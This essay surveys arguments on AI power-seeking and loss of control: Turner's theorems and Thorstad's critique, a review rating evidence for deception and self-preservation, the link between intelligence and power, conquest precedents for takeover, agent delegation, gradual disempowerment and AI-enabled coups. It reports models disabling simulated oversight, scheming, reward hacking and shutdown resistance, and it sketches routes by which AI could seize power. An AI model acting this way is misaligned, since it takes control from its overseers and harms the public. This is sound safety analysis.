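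Seeking POWER isn't always optimal. In one of their counterexamples, going north can lead to any of three final states, and going north-east can lead to two of the same three by a quicker route. North has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but with random rewards it is the best choice only a third of the time, when the state that can only be reached that way has the highest reward. Otherwise, going north-east reaches the best state sooner.

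The theorems cover agents that behave optimally in finite environments they can fully observe. Real AI systems usually see only part of their surroundings, and training rarely makes them optimal. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise, but they say they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. They conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also acknowledge that treating all rearrangements as equally important is a simplification, because developers try to give a system good goals and do not assign rewards at random.

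### Would agents pursue power, and how much?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as money, would increase an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
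- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but the option model supports only Goal Realization. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people seek total control over humanity, partly, he thinks, because most find the prospect unappealing.

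A misaligned system might lack those restraints, but not every misaligned goal is harmful. Thorstad argues that the danger requires a more extreme misalignment. A system might treat human disempowerment as far less bad than it is, or it might value some other goal so highly that the gains it could achieve outweighed the harm.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagines an extreme case in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test treatments on them. Thorstad replies that this scenario assumes the system has a very primitive understanding of its instructions. When he put the scenario to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it answered that it would not infect anyone and that the purpose was to save lives.

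That answer is good evidence that language models can recognise the mistake, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do. In the laboratory tests mentioned earlier, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system, although models of that kind can usually explain why doing so would be wrong. Still, Thorstad is right that small game-playing agents with odd goals do not show that advanced systems will have catastrophic goals.

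He has three objections to using Turner's theorems to fill this gap. The first is that they mainly concern avoiding shutdown. They help explain why a system with a harmful plan would resist people who tried to stop it, but not why it would have such a plan. A system could also avoid shutdown in order to keep saving whales. The objection is correct, but a system that resists shutdown is a problem even if its goal seems harmless, because people can no longer fix mistakes they discover later.

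The second objection uses a thought experiment. Developers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. An agent there can do things like count sheep, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. So either developers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same and treat them like a single shutdown state. The second is much more plausible, and if it is right, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will choose. This is a real weakness in arguments from counting, because their result depends on how somebody divides the world into states.

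Thorstad's last objection is that rearranged goals may not be goals the agent could easily have had. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady cross the street and robbing her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but that doesn't mean he was likely to grow up to be a criminal. Training, like upbringing, makes some goals much more likely than others. The theorems don't cover training, so they can't show whether it makes safe goals likely enough.

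According to Thorstad, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options, but argues that disempowering humanity could destroy options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. Gallow also concludes that showing agents will seek power in a troubling way requires stronger assumptions about their nature and motives. Bales and colleagues describe his verdict as mixed, with some subgoals plausibly convergent and others not. They add that his negative results assume an agent's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, which real systems' desires would not be. The same criticism applies to arguments for danger that count how many possible goals favour gaining power.

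Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but doubts that it is much use for prediction, because it isn't always possible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. It is unclear, for example, whether a seat in parliament or a large fortune gives more power, since each is better for some purposes. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that controlled everything could have both the seat and the fortune, so comparing them would matter less.

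If Tarsney is right, an agent's means affect its incentives as well as its chances of success. A system with little access to the world might do best by trading with people, but if it controlled factories and communications, it might do better by taking what it needed.

Levinstein and Rushing also think an agent's starting means affect which kind of power it would seek. They observe that most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would avoid becoming President of the United States because the job would interfere with their other goals. An AI system without a body might want people around to do physical work for it, and so have a reason to leave them in control of much of the world. That reason would weaken if robots could do the work.

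The goals that real systems will have are what matter in the end. Bales and colleagues credit this point to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and suggest that both sides pay more attention to which goals are likely. They also mention that somebody could deliberately give a system the goal of gaining power, a possibility that doesn't depend on any theory of instrumental convergence.

### Evidence from tests of AI systems

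*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found no public examples of AI systems seeking power because of misaligned goals. It found strong evidence that systems exploit badly specified rewards, but the case for power-seeking rested mostly on conceptual arguments and formal proofs. Hadshar concluded that the evidence was concerning but inconclusive. The review also drew on interviews with six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, none of whom was a sceptic.

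Since then, researchers have published many experiments on related behaviour. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined how well 19 recent studies support the fear that developers could become unable to predict or steer a power-seeking system. They looked for evidence of eight properties that would contribute to this loss of control.

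For each study, three of the researchers independently rated the quality of the evidence on three questions, and a majority vote settled disagreements:

1. Does the test measure the property it claims to measure? A test of deception, for example, might only detect that a model is repeating patterns from its training data.
2. Does it cover the whole property, or only a narrow part?
3. Would the result hold outside the laboratory?

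The possible ratings were "reasonable", "caution" and "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". If most of the ratings were "caution", the evidence made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the study had found it. If most were "reasonable", the evidence made it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The researchers then weighed the studies of each property together.

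| Property | Overall verdict |
|---|---|
| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits the training but fails elsewhere) | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |
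| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |

Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments. Several studies found models that pretended to share their developers' aims or schemed against them, but the prompts were artificial, so it is uncertain whether the models were really pursuing a goal. The two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. The best-designed study of situational awareness found evidence against it, and the studies that found evidence for it could not rule out that models had simply memorised facts about themselves. Stricter scoring would change this verdict to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

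Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible", by which they mean that the evidence points towards the danger but has serious limitations, not that the probability is low. None of the 19 studies did well on whether its results would hold in the real world. Realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties may be impossible to get responsibly, because a fully realistic test of whether a system can escape human control could itself cause the harm.

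The evidence probably looks stronger than it is because Uuk and colleagues selected studies partly for their influence, and experiments with alarming results get more attention than those that find nothing. However, the review covers models available up to mid-2025, and METR's time horizons have grown several times longer since then. Results from the older models could therefore underestimate what current ones can do, although longer horizons do not show that a system seeks power.

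The eight properties do not include acquiring resources, so the review is more informative about abilities and tendencies that would help a system seek power than about whether it would seek it. Uuk and colleagues also rated each property separately and did not model how they combine. A system that deceives people skilfully but cannot keep itself running would be much easier to stop than one that could do both.

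## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

An agent can have good reason to seek power and still be unable to get it, just as most people who want to be rich never become rich. The argument for catastrophe therefore also needs the claim that a system starting with little power can gain much more through its intelligence.

Greater intelligence would bring greater power by definition if intelligence meant success in achieving goals. Patel (2026) shows in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that this definition is odd, because it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

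### The comparison with chimpanzees

Chimpanzees are stronger than humans, but their survival now depends largely on what humans decide about forests, hunting and conservation. Bostrom, Russell and others attribute this to intelligence. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, so a fairly modest change in brains seems to have given humans control over chimpanzees' fate. If that is right, people who build something more intelligent than themselves could end up in the chimpanzees' position.

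Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they train AI systems and what they connect those systems to.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised a similar objection in *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence* (2015), his review of Bostrom's book. He disputes the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Humans became far more powerful after a relatively small increase in brain size, but much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to people as people compare to mice. Davis asks what would follow if it compared to people more as an elephant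 compares to a mouse. Grace (2022) makes the same point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observing that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them or have obviously more control over the environment.

The best reply is that intelligence brings great power only above some threshold. Elephants cannot write down a discovery, draw up a contract or improve a tool over several generations. AI systems already use language and write programs, so they are not in the elephant's position. This answers Davis's example, but it also weakens the comparison with chimpanzees. If humans pulled ahead because they crossed a threshold, their success is poor evidence about what happens when an agent already above the threshold becomes more intelligent.

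### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six kinds of task through which an AI system could turn intelligence into power, a process that comparing species does not explain. He says that a system has a "superpower" if it is good enough at one of these tasks.

| Superpower | How it could bring power |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | A system that excels at AI research could make itself or its successors more intelligent. |
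| Strategising | Better planning and forecasting could help it reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents. |
| Social manipulation | By understanding and persuading people, it could recruit those who have the money, authority or hands that it lacks. |
| Hacking | It could exploit flaws in computer systems to steal money, use other people's computers or take over machines. |
| Technology research | It could design new weapons, surveillance equipment or industrial processes. |
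| Economic productivity | It could do work that people pay for, and spend the income on equipment, services and influence. |

One superpower could lead to another. A system that wrote valuable software could rent computers with the income and use them for AI research. Bostrom thinks that a system might need only intelligence amplification at first, because it could use that to acquire the other five.

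Some tasks leave more room than others for an AI to outperform people. Grace points out that nobody can play noughts and crosses much better than a competent adult, and that forks are already close to as good as they can be. In a competition, however, being better than an opponent stays valuable as long as the opponent keeps competing. Strategising, manipulation and hacking are competitive in this way, so they are more plausible sources of a large advantage than tasks where people already get most of the possible benefit.

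Every route in the table also needs something outside the system. Hacking requires a connection to a computer with a security flaw. Paid work requires a customer and somewhere to keep the money. A new technology designed by the system still has to be built by somebody. Bostrom's list shows several ways intelligence could bring power, but some or all of them may be unavailable to a particular system.

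### Individual brains or shared culture?

The comparison with chimpanzees also depends on the assumption that humans owe their dominance to individual intelligence. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that they owe it mainly to culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation learns from the last and adds to. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861, in an area where the Yandruwandha people had lived for many generations. The explorers tried to live on nardoo, a local fern, but apparently did not know how to prepare it safely, and both died. A companion, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in and fed him.

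Experiments with apes and children support Henrich's view. Esther Herrmann and colleagues, in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but about twice as well on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching somebody else. Carlsmith likewise accepts that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

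Grace illustrates the point with Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of what Bob has came from the intelligence of other people, including Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob also benefits from better coordination, through banks, instant messaging and the internet.

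Grace thinks that people who expect a slightly superhuman AI to invent superhuman technology are confusing what one person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century. A system somewhat more intelligent than von Neumann might greatly reduce the effort one research project requires, but it would not outdo humanity across many projects.

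She notes an exception to her argument in a note. Some problems depend on the best individual, and adding people helps little. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine, but nobody can solve one of difficulty ten, so society as a whole can't either. The first AI system that could solve it would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it would surpass all of humanity at this task. How far intelligence can make up for having fewer people therefore depends on whether a project consists mostly of a few hard ideas or a lot of ordinary work.

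Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include other agents, language and technology. An agent's performance generally changes when its context does. On this view, a test of an AI system with good tools and clear instructions measures both the system and its situation, so the result may not predict how well the system would do without them.

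Individual intelligence still matters alongside culture. Chimpanzees raised among humans do not learn engineering, so an animal needs certain abilities before it can use what others have learned. Culture and intelligence also developed together. Scientific American's *Human Uniqueness and the Future* describes a proposal, originating with Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, that culture has been the dominant force of natural selection on modern humans.

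An AI system also would not have to start where Alice did. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, and AI systems can use software that people have already built. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily do better than humans at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. If so, they could be in a stronger position under the cultural explanation than under the individual one. She is less sure that they will acquire all of humanity's knowledge. People also learn by copying customs and working beside others, and a factory owner benefits from knowledge built into the machines that may not be written down anywhere.

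Access to society's knowledge is also different from a place in society. Bob's power depends on having a job, a bank account, legal rights and people who listen to him. An AI system could know everything Bob knows and have none of these.

### Intelligence and success among people

If intelligence readily brought power, the most intelligent people would tend to have the most power. They do somewhat better than average, but the effect is small. Grace gives a very rough estimate that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 more a year than those with an average IQ of 100. Jay Zagorsky's *Do You Have to Be Smart to Be Rich?* (2007), which used a long-running American survey, found an income difference of about this size but, after allowing for other factors, no clear relationship between IQ and wealth. Wealth is arguably a better measure of power than income, because people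 can spend only the money they have kept.

Larger reviews also find a modest link. Tarmo Strenze's *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (2007) combined studies that tested people when they were young and recorded what happened to them later. The correlation between intelligence and income was about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that correlation shows that intelligence accounted for only about 4% of the variation in income. The correlation with education was much higher, at more than 0.5.

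In *Intelligence and Leadership* (2004), Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership across 151 samples, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in leadership. More intelligence may not always help. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017), John Antonakis and colleagues asked people to rate mid-level managers, and the ratings peaked at an IQ of around 120 and then fell. The ratings measure how colleagues saw the managers, and a leader whom others find hard to follow may lose influence even if the leader's decisions are good.

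The Swedish army data that Barak and Edelman use fit this pattern, and Grace adds that elected politicians score only slightly higher than other people on average. She also observes that writers, comedians and others who impress an audience with their intelligence often become very successful, while scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make choices about the world, less often become rich and famous. She suspects the difference might only reflect which professions give most of the rewards to a few winners.

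These studies compare fairly similar people, and a weak correlation within a narrow range can exist alongside a large effect outside it, so they may reveal little about a much more intelligent system. For example, height is a poor guide to who is best among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall, but a team of people 150 centimetres tall would still lose to them.

Grace doubts that the human range is so narrow. In chess, the Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Each 400 points of difference multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. She puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, or a ratio of 100,000 to 1. She roughly estimates the gap between an amateur and a program that moves at random at 400 to 2,800 points. Computers reached amateur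 level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, so they took about four decades to cross the human range.

This is good evidence that people differ widely in particular skills, but weaker evidence about power, because chess players start with the same pieces and the result depends directly on their skill. In ordinary life, differences in inheritance, contacts, health and luck can hide the effect of skill. Within the human range, intelligence therefore looks like one advantage among many. The data do not show whether a much larger difference in intelligence would be decisive.

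### Can intelligence make up for a poor start?

Grace asks why an agent with more intelligence should overtake one with more of everything else. Suppose Charlotte is more intelligent than David, but he has more money, more allies and a better reputation. The argument for catastrophe depends on Charlotte's share of control growing until she is ahead. Grace sees no theoretical reason to expect this, because David can use his advantages to gain more too.

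In chess, skill can make up for some missing resources. Specially trained programs that start without a queen now beat most amateurs at fast chess. But even a perfect player who started with only a king and a pawn would lose to a competent opponent.

Outside a game, the answer depends on how fast each side's resources grow. Suppose an AI system starts with a thousandth of what everyone else has, and everyone else's resources grow by 3% a year. The system is skilled enough to gain 100% a year on what it has, but it keeps only a fraction *k* of its gains, because the rest goes to its owners. Its resources then grow by a factor of 1 + *k* each year, and it catches up after

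ln(1,000) / ln((1 + *k*)/1.03) years,

provided that *k* is greater than 0.03.

| Share of gains kept | Growth per year | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 10 years |
| Half | 50% | 18 years |
| A tenth | 10% | 105 years |
| 3% or less | 3% or less | Never |

If the system keeps everything it earns, starting with a ten-thousandth instead of a thousandth would add only about three and a half years. The share it keeps matters far more. Grace expects that people will own AI systems and generally not pay them wages, so the proceeds of their work will go to the owners. A brilliant system could then make its owners very rich without gaining any power itself, except for any influence it slipped into its work. Her example is advertising copy that satisfies the customer and also slightly advances the system's own goals.

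The model is too simple because it leaves out factors that could slow an AI's growth and others that could speed it up. An agent that doubled its resources every year would soon run into limits, and people might intervene well before it caught up. But a system that could hack or deceive people might take resources nobody had agreed to give it. In that case, intelligence affects both how fast the system can grow and how much it keeps.

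Grace also tests the argument for catastrophe by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, can do things no individual could, seek power and do not share all of humanity's values, but most people do not expect them to destroy humanity. She concludes that the original argument proves too much unless it identifies a relevant difference between AI systems and corporations. Carlsmith argues that corporations differ because they consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them in important ways. A company made up entirely of AI systems would lack both restraints.

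### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Small groups have sometimes quickly overcome much larger opponents. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), uses three historical cases to argue that an AI system might need only a moderate advantage to do the same. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro's 168 men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca, while Atahualpa's army of tens of thousands was nearby. Afonso de Albuquerque captured the port of Malacca in 1511 with about 1,200 men, as part of a campaign to control trade in the Indian Ocean.

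Kokotajlo points out that these conquerors had a tiny fraction of the world's resources, knew very little about the places they invaded and often quarrelled among themselves. Their technology and strategy were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. He concludes that a small AI system taking over the world in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people often think.

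But the Spanish had a great deal of help. Cortés allied with Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Aztecs. In 1520, the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses. Smallpox then reached the city and killed many of its people, including the new ruler, Cuitláhuac. When Cortés came back to besiege the city, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous allies. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother Huáscar, which began after their father died, perhaps of smallpox. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasises epidemic disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel weapons over the conquerors' brilliance.

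Commenters, including Matthew Barnett, stressed the role of disease, and Kokotajlo then limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. The objection applies less to Albuquerque, because people around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries. But he relied on powerful ships and guns, captured ports rather than large inland empires, and failed to take Aden in 1513.

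Kokotajlo also chose conquests that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived. An estimate of how often small forces win would have to include failed expeditions like his.

Cortés's allies are ambiguous evidence on whether greater intelligence brings greater power. He did not conquer an empire with 500 men alone, but to gain allies he had to recognise the divisions in Mexico and persuade people to fight on his side. Those skills are close to what Bostrom means by strategising and social manipulation. An AI system could likewise start with very little and gain most of its resources from people who hoped to use it against their rivals.

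The conquests are only indirect evidence about intelligence. There is no reason to think that the Spanish were born more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas. The Spanish had different weapons, immunity to some diseases and experience of earlier conquests, including the tactic of capturing a ruler. But the conquests do show that a side that starts with far fewer resources can win, especially when its opponents are divided and don't yet understand the threat.

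### People who have AI tools

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think the debate puts too much weight on intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they write that power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", is what matters for AI's effects. Modern humans differ little biologically from ancient humans, but they can change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this difference in power to knowledge, tools and technology, and AI is another such technology.

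They therefore compare AI systems with people who have AI, and see no useful sense in which AI is "more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI". In their view, human intelligence is special because people can use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own. They accept that people are slow, which is why a human partner adds almost nothing to a chess program. But in many other areas, they think, some error is unavoidable because events are partly random, and people are already close to the lowest error possible.

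*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that this comparison is true almost by definition, because if people get credit for whatever their AI tools can do, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in people. It also argues that tool use isn't unique to humans, since AI systems already use tools, and that these systems have in a sense absorbed other intelligences too, because they were trained on human knowledge. It suggests that technology itself came from intelligence.

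That question does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because the people who invent a technology need not be the ones who gain power from it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* partly accepts this when it discusses Patel. It concedes that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, but says that they hire those who are. Physicists who work for a government, for example, give it power without controlling it. The paper expects AI systems to hire people and other AI systems in the same way, but an employer needs money and some way to make its workers do what it wants.

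Chess supports the reply more strongly. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted chess played by teams of people and computers, and he argued for years that such teams beat the best computers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says the human had become useless to the team by about 2013. It adds that other fields have obstacles besides speed. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, raised accuracy from about 40% to about 90%, which suggests that people had mistaken their own limit for a natural one.

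Both examples have weaknesses. Chess has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of practice games, while nobody can replay a negotiation or a war. AlphaFold is a tool that scientists use, so it also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of people gaining power through technology.

Forecasting is a better test because it involves uncertain events in the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple software. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls this prediction close to falsified. It cites results from the Forecasting Research Institute in which language models beat the median member of the public but remained about 20% behind "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. If the trend continued, the models would match superforecasters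 by mid-2027. Matching individuals would still not show that AI could clearly beat a trained team with software, which Narayanan and Kapoor predicted it would not do.

Comparing AI with people who have AI also assumes that the people's AI is on their side. A general's AI adviser might help the opponent instead, like the misaligned systems guarding a network. People could use a weaker system that they have more reason to trust, but they would then lose some of the advantage the comparison assumes they have.

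## Power that people grant, and proposals to withhold it

People give AI systems some power that the systems would otherwise have to win. Companies and governments connect these systems to bank accounts, machines and records because they need this access to do their work. Each connection also gives a system some of the means to carry out a harmful plan, whether or not it has one.

### Three factors outside the system

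*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) focuses on deployment context, affordances and permissions, three factors that people can change without altering the AI system itself. Deployment context combines the system's intended use with the environment where people use it. An army might use one AI system to transcribe old documents and another to select targets. The environment is the same, but only target selection is a high-stakes context, where a malfunction could do severe damage and spread before anyone had time to respond. The playbook also classifies critical infrastructure and AI research as high-stakes.

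They chose these factors because companies can act on them now, for example by deciding whether their software may send money. A rule based on a system's abilities would be hard to write while experts disagree about which abilities are dangerous.

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI assistant to handle its suppliers' invoices. The assistant's intelligence stays the same throughout the following changes.

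| Change | Factor | What the assistant can now cause |
|---|---|---|
| It drafts payments, and an accountant types them into the bank's website. | Starting point | A wrong payment, if the accountant misses an error |
| It gets a connection to the bank, but can only queue payments for her approval. | Affordance | More wrong payments, because she now clicks through a list |
| It may pay approved suppliers up to $1,000 without asking her. | Permission | Excessive, repeated or missing payments before anyone looks |
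| It may add suppliers to the approved list. | Permission | Payments to anyone with a bank account |
| The company starts making hospital beds. | Deployment context | A shortage of beds, if a missing payment stops deliveries of parts |

The permission to add suppliers makes a large difference, even though it sounds like a clerical detail. It would let the assistant pay for rented computers or a stranger's help, when previously the money could go only to firms that somebody at the company had chosen. The $1,000 limit does little to prevent this, because it applies to each payment separately. An assistant that made 2,000 payments overnight could move $2 million without exceeding it, so the company would also need a limit on the daily total.

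### Formal authority and practical influence

Formal authority is the right to make a decision, and practical influence is how much someone's actions or advice determine the result. An AI assistant that only drafts payments for an accountant to approve has no formal authority. But if the accountant approves 300 drafts a day without reading them, the assistant decides in practice who gets the money. Formal authority can also exist without much influence. For example, a constitutional monarch may sign every law but have little effect on what the laws say.

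The assistant's influence depends on whether the accountant would notice a bad draft. The share of drafts she approves is a poor measure of this, because even a careful accountant would approve nearly all of a good assistant's drafts. The company could test whether she would notice by occasionally adding a false invoice to the queue.

An AI's influence can grow without anyone deciding to grant it and without any change to its list of permissions. If the assistant also summarises the suppliers' contracts, the accountant may stop reading them and then rely on the assistant for the facts she needs to check its work.

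### How much people delegate now

Large companies are delegating more work to AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The survey defined agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own.

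The figures are much lower within any one part of a business. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The survey counts organisations equally whether their agents sort customer complaints or spend money, so it is weak evidence of how much authority the agents have.

Anthropic's *Economic Index* reports that when businesses connect their own programs to the company's Claude models, 77% of uses follow automation patterns, in which people hand over a task instead of working through it with the model. On the Claude.ai website, the share is about half.

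Anthropic also measures delegation in its own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index that the company published in September 2026, which uses an Epoch AI scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic says Claude "leads" such work. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic found no work at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.

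Anthropic produced the figure itself, using its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which could allow an independent check. Work at AL4 still starts with a person's instruction, so even if the figure is right, it does not mean that Claude chose a quarter of Anthropic's research projects. But the rise took only about six months and happened in one of the contexts that Stix and her colleagues consider high-stakes.

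### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this kind of delegation could eventually disempower humanity even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people. A company needs workers, and a government needs people who can pay taxes.
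3. If AI replaces human work and decisions, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little when the employer can use AI, and people who have lost their wages have less to spend.
4. Some existing incentives reward results that are bad for people, and AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one area spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing politics and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers.
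6. People eventually cannot command resources or influence what happens, and may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

The second step is the least familiar because nobody has seen an economy that doesn't need people. Wages and other payments for work have made up about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of it. Kulveit and his colleagues think that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens.

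They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich, perhaps through a basic income, but AI systems direct a growing share of the economy. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this route to catastrophe as unintentional and involving many agents. Such a catastrophe requires no secret plan or single powerful agent, so removing any one system may not solve the problem.

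The argument is stronger for most people losing influence than for everyone losing it. If wages disappeared, the income would go to the people who own AI systems. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if these owners also stopped making the important decisions. Kulveit and his colleagues expect this to happen because AI systems will work too fast, and at too large a scale, for anyone to supervise closely. That is plausible, but the long record of wages is not evidence for it.

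Governments also represent their citizens for reasons other than depending on their work. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, though it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs its people to work.

Replacement has also been slower than managers predicted. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had, although 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stopped while much of the economy still needed people, they would keep some bargaining power.

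### Can people take authority back?

Kulveit and his colleagues argue that people who noticed what was happening would struggle to reverse it, because they would have to use one weakened institution to repair another. Voters might ask the government to protect jobs, for example, when the companies replacing workers already had great influence over the government.

People can also keep the right to take authority back after they have lost the ability to do so. The furniture maker could cancel its assistant's access to the bank in a minute. But if it had dismissed its accountants, it would not be able to pay its suppliers until it hired new ones, who would have to learn a system nobody at the company fully understood. Meanwhile, competitors that kept their assistants would be ahead.

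Some losses happen too quickly for people to intervene. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The firm was free to switch off the software at any time, but its staff first had to work out what was going wrong.

The objection is good where people have prepared. A company can keep enough trained staff to work without its AI assistant and practise doing so, as hospitals test their emergency generators. This preparation costs money every year and brings no visible benefit until something fails, so it is easy to cut.

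### When a person has the power and AI supplies the plans

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine the more deliberate danger that someone who already has some power could use advanced AI for the planning and labour needed to take over a country. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to do this, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

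The summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on other people today. Armies need personnel and governments need civil servants, and some of them may refuse. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building. AI could remove this obstacle, and Forethought, the research organisation behind the report, lists three ways it could help:

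- **Open loyalty to the leaders.** An institution could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the people at the top.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody could build a system that appeared to serve the army or the state but really served them. The loyalty might be very hard to detect.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep for themselves the best AI for developing weapons, planning strategy or attacking computer systems.

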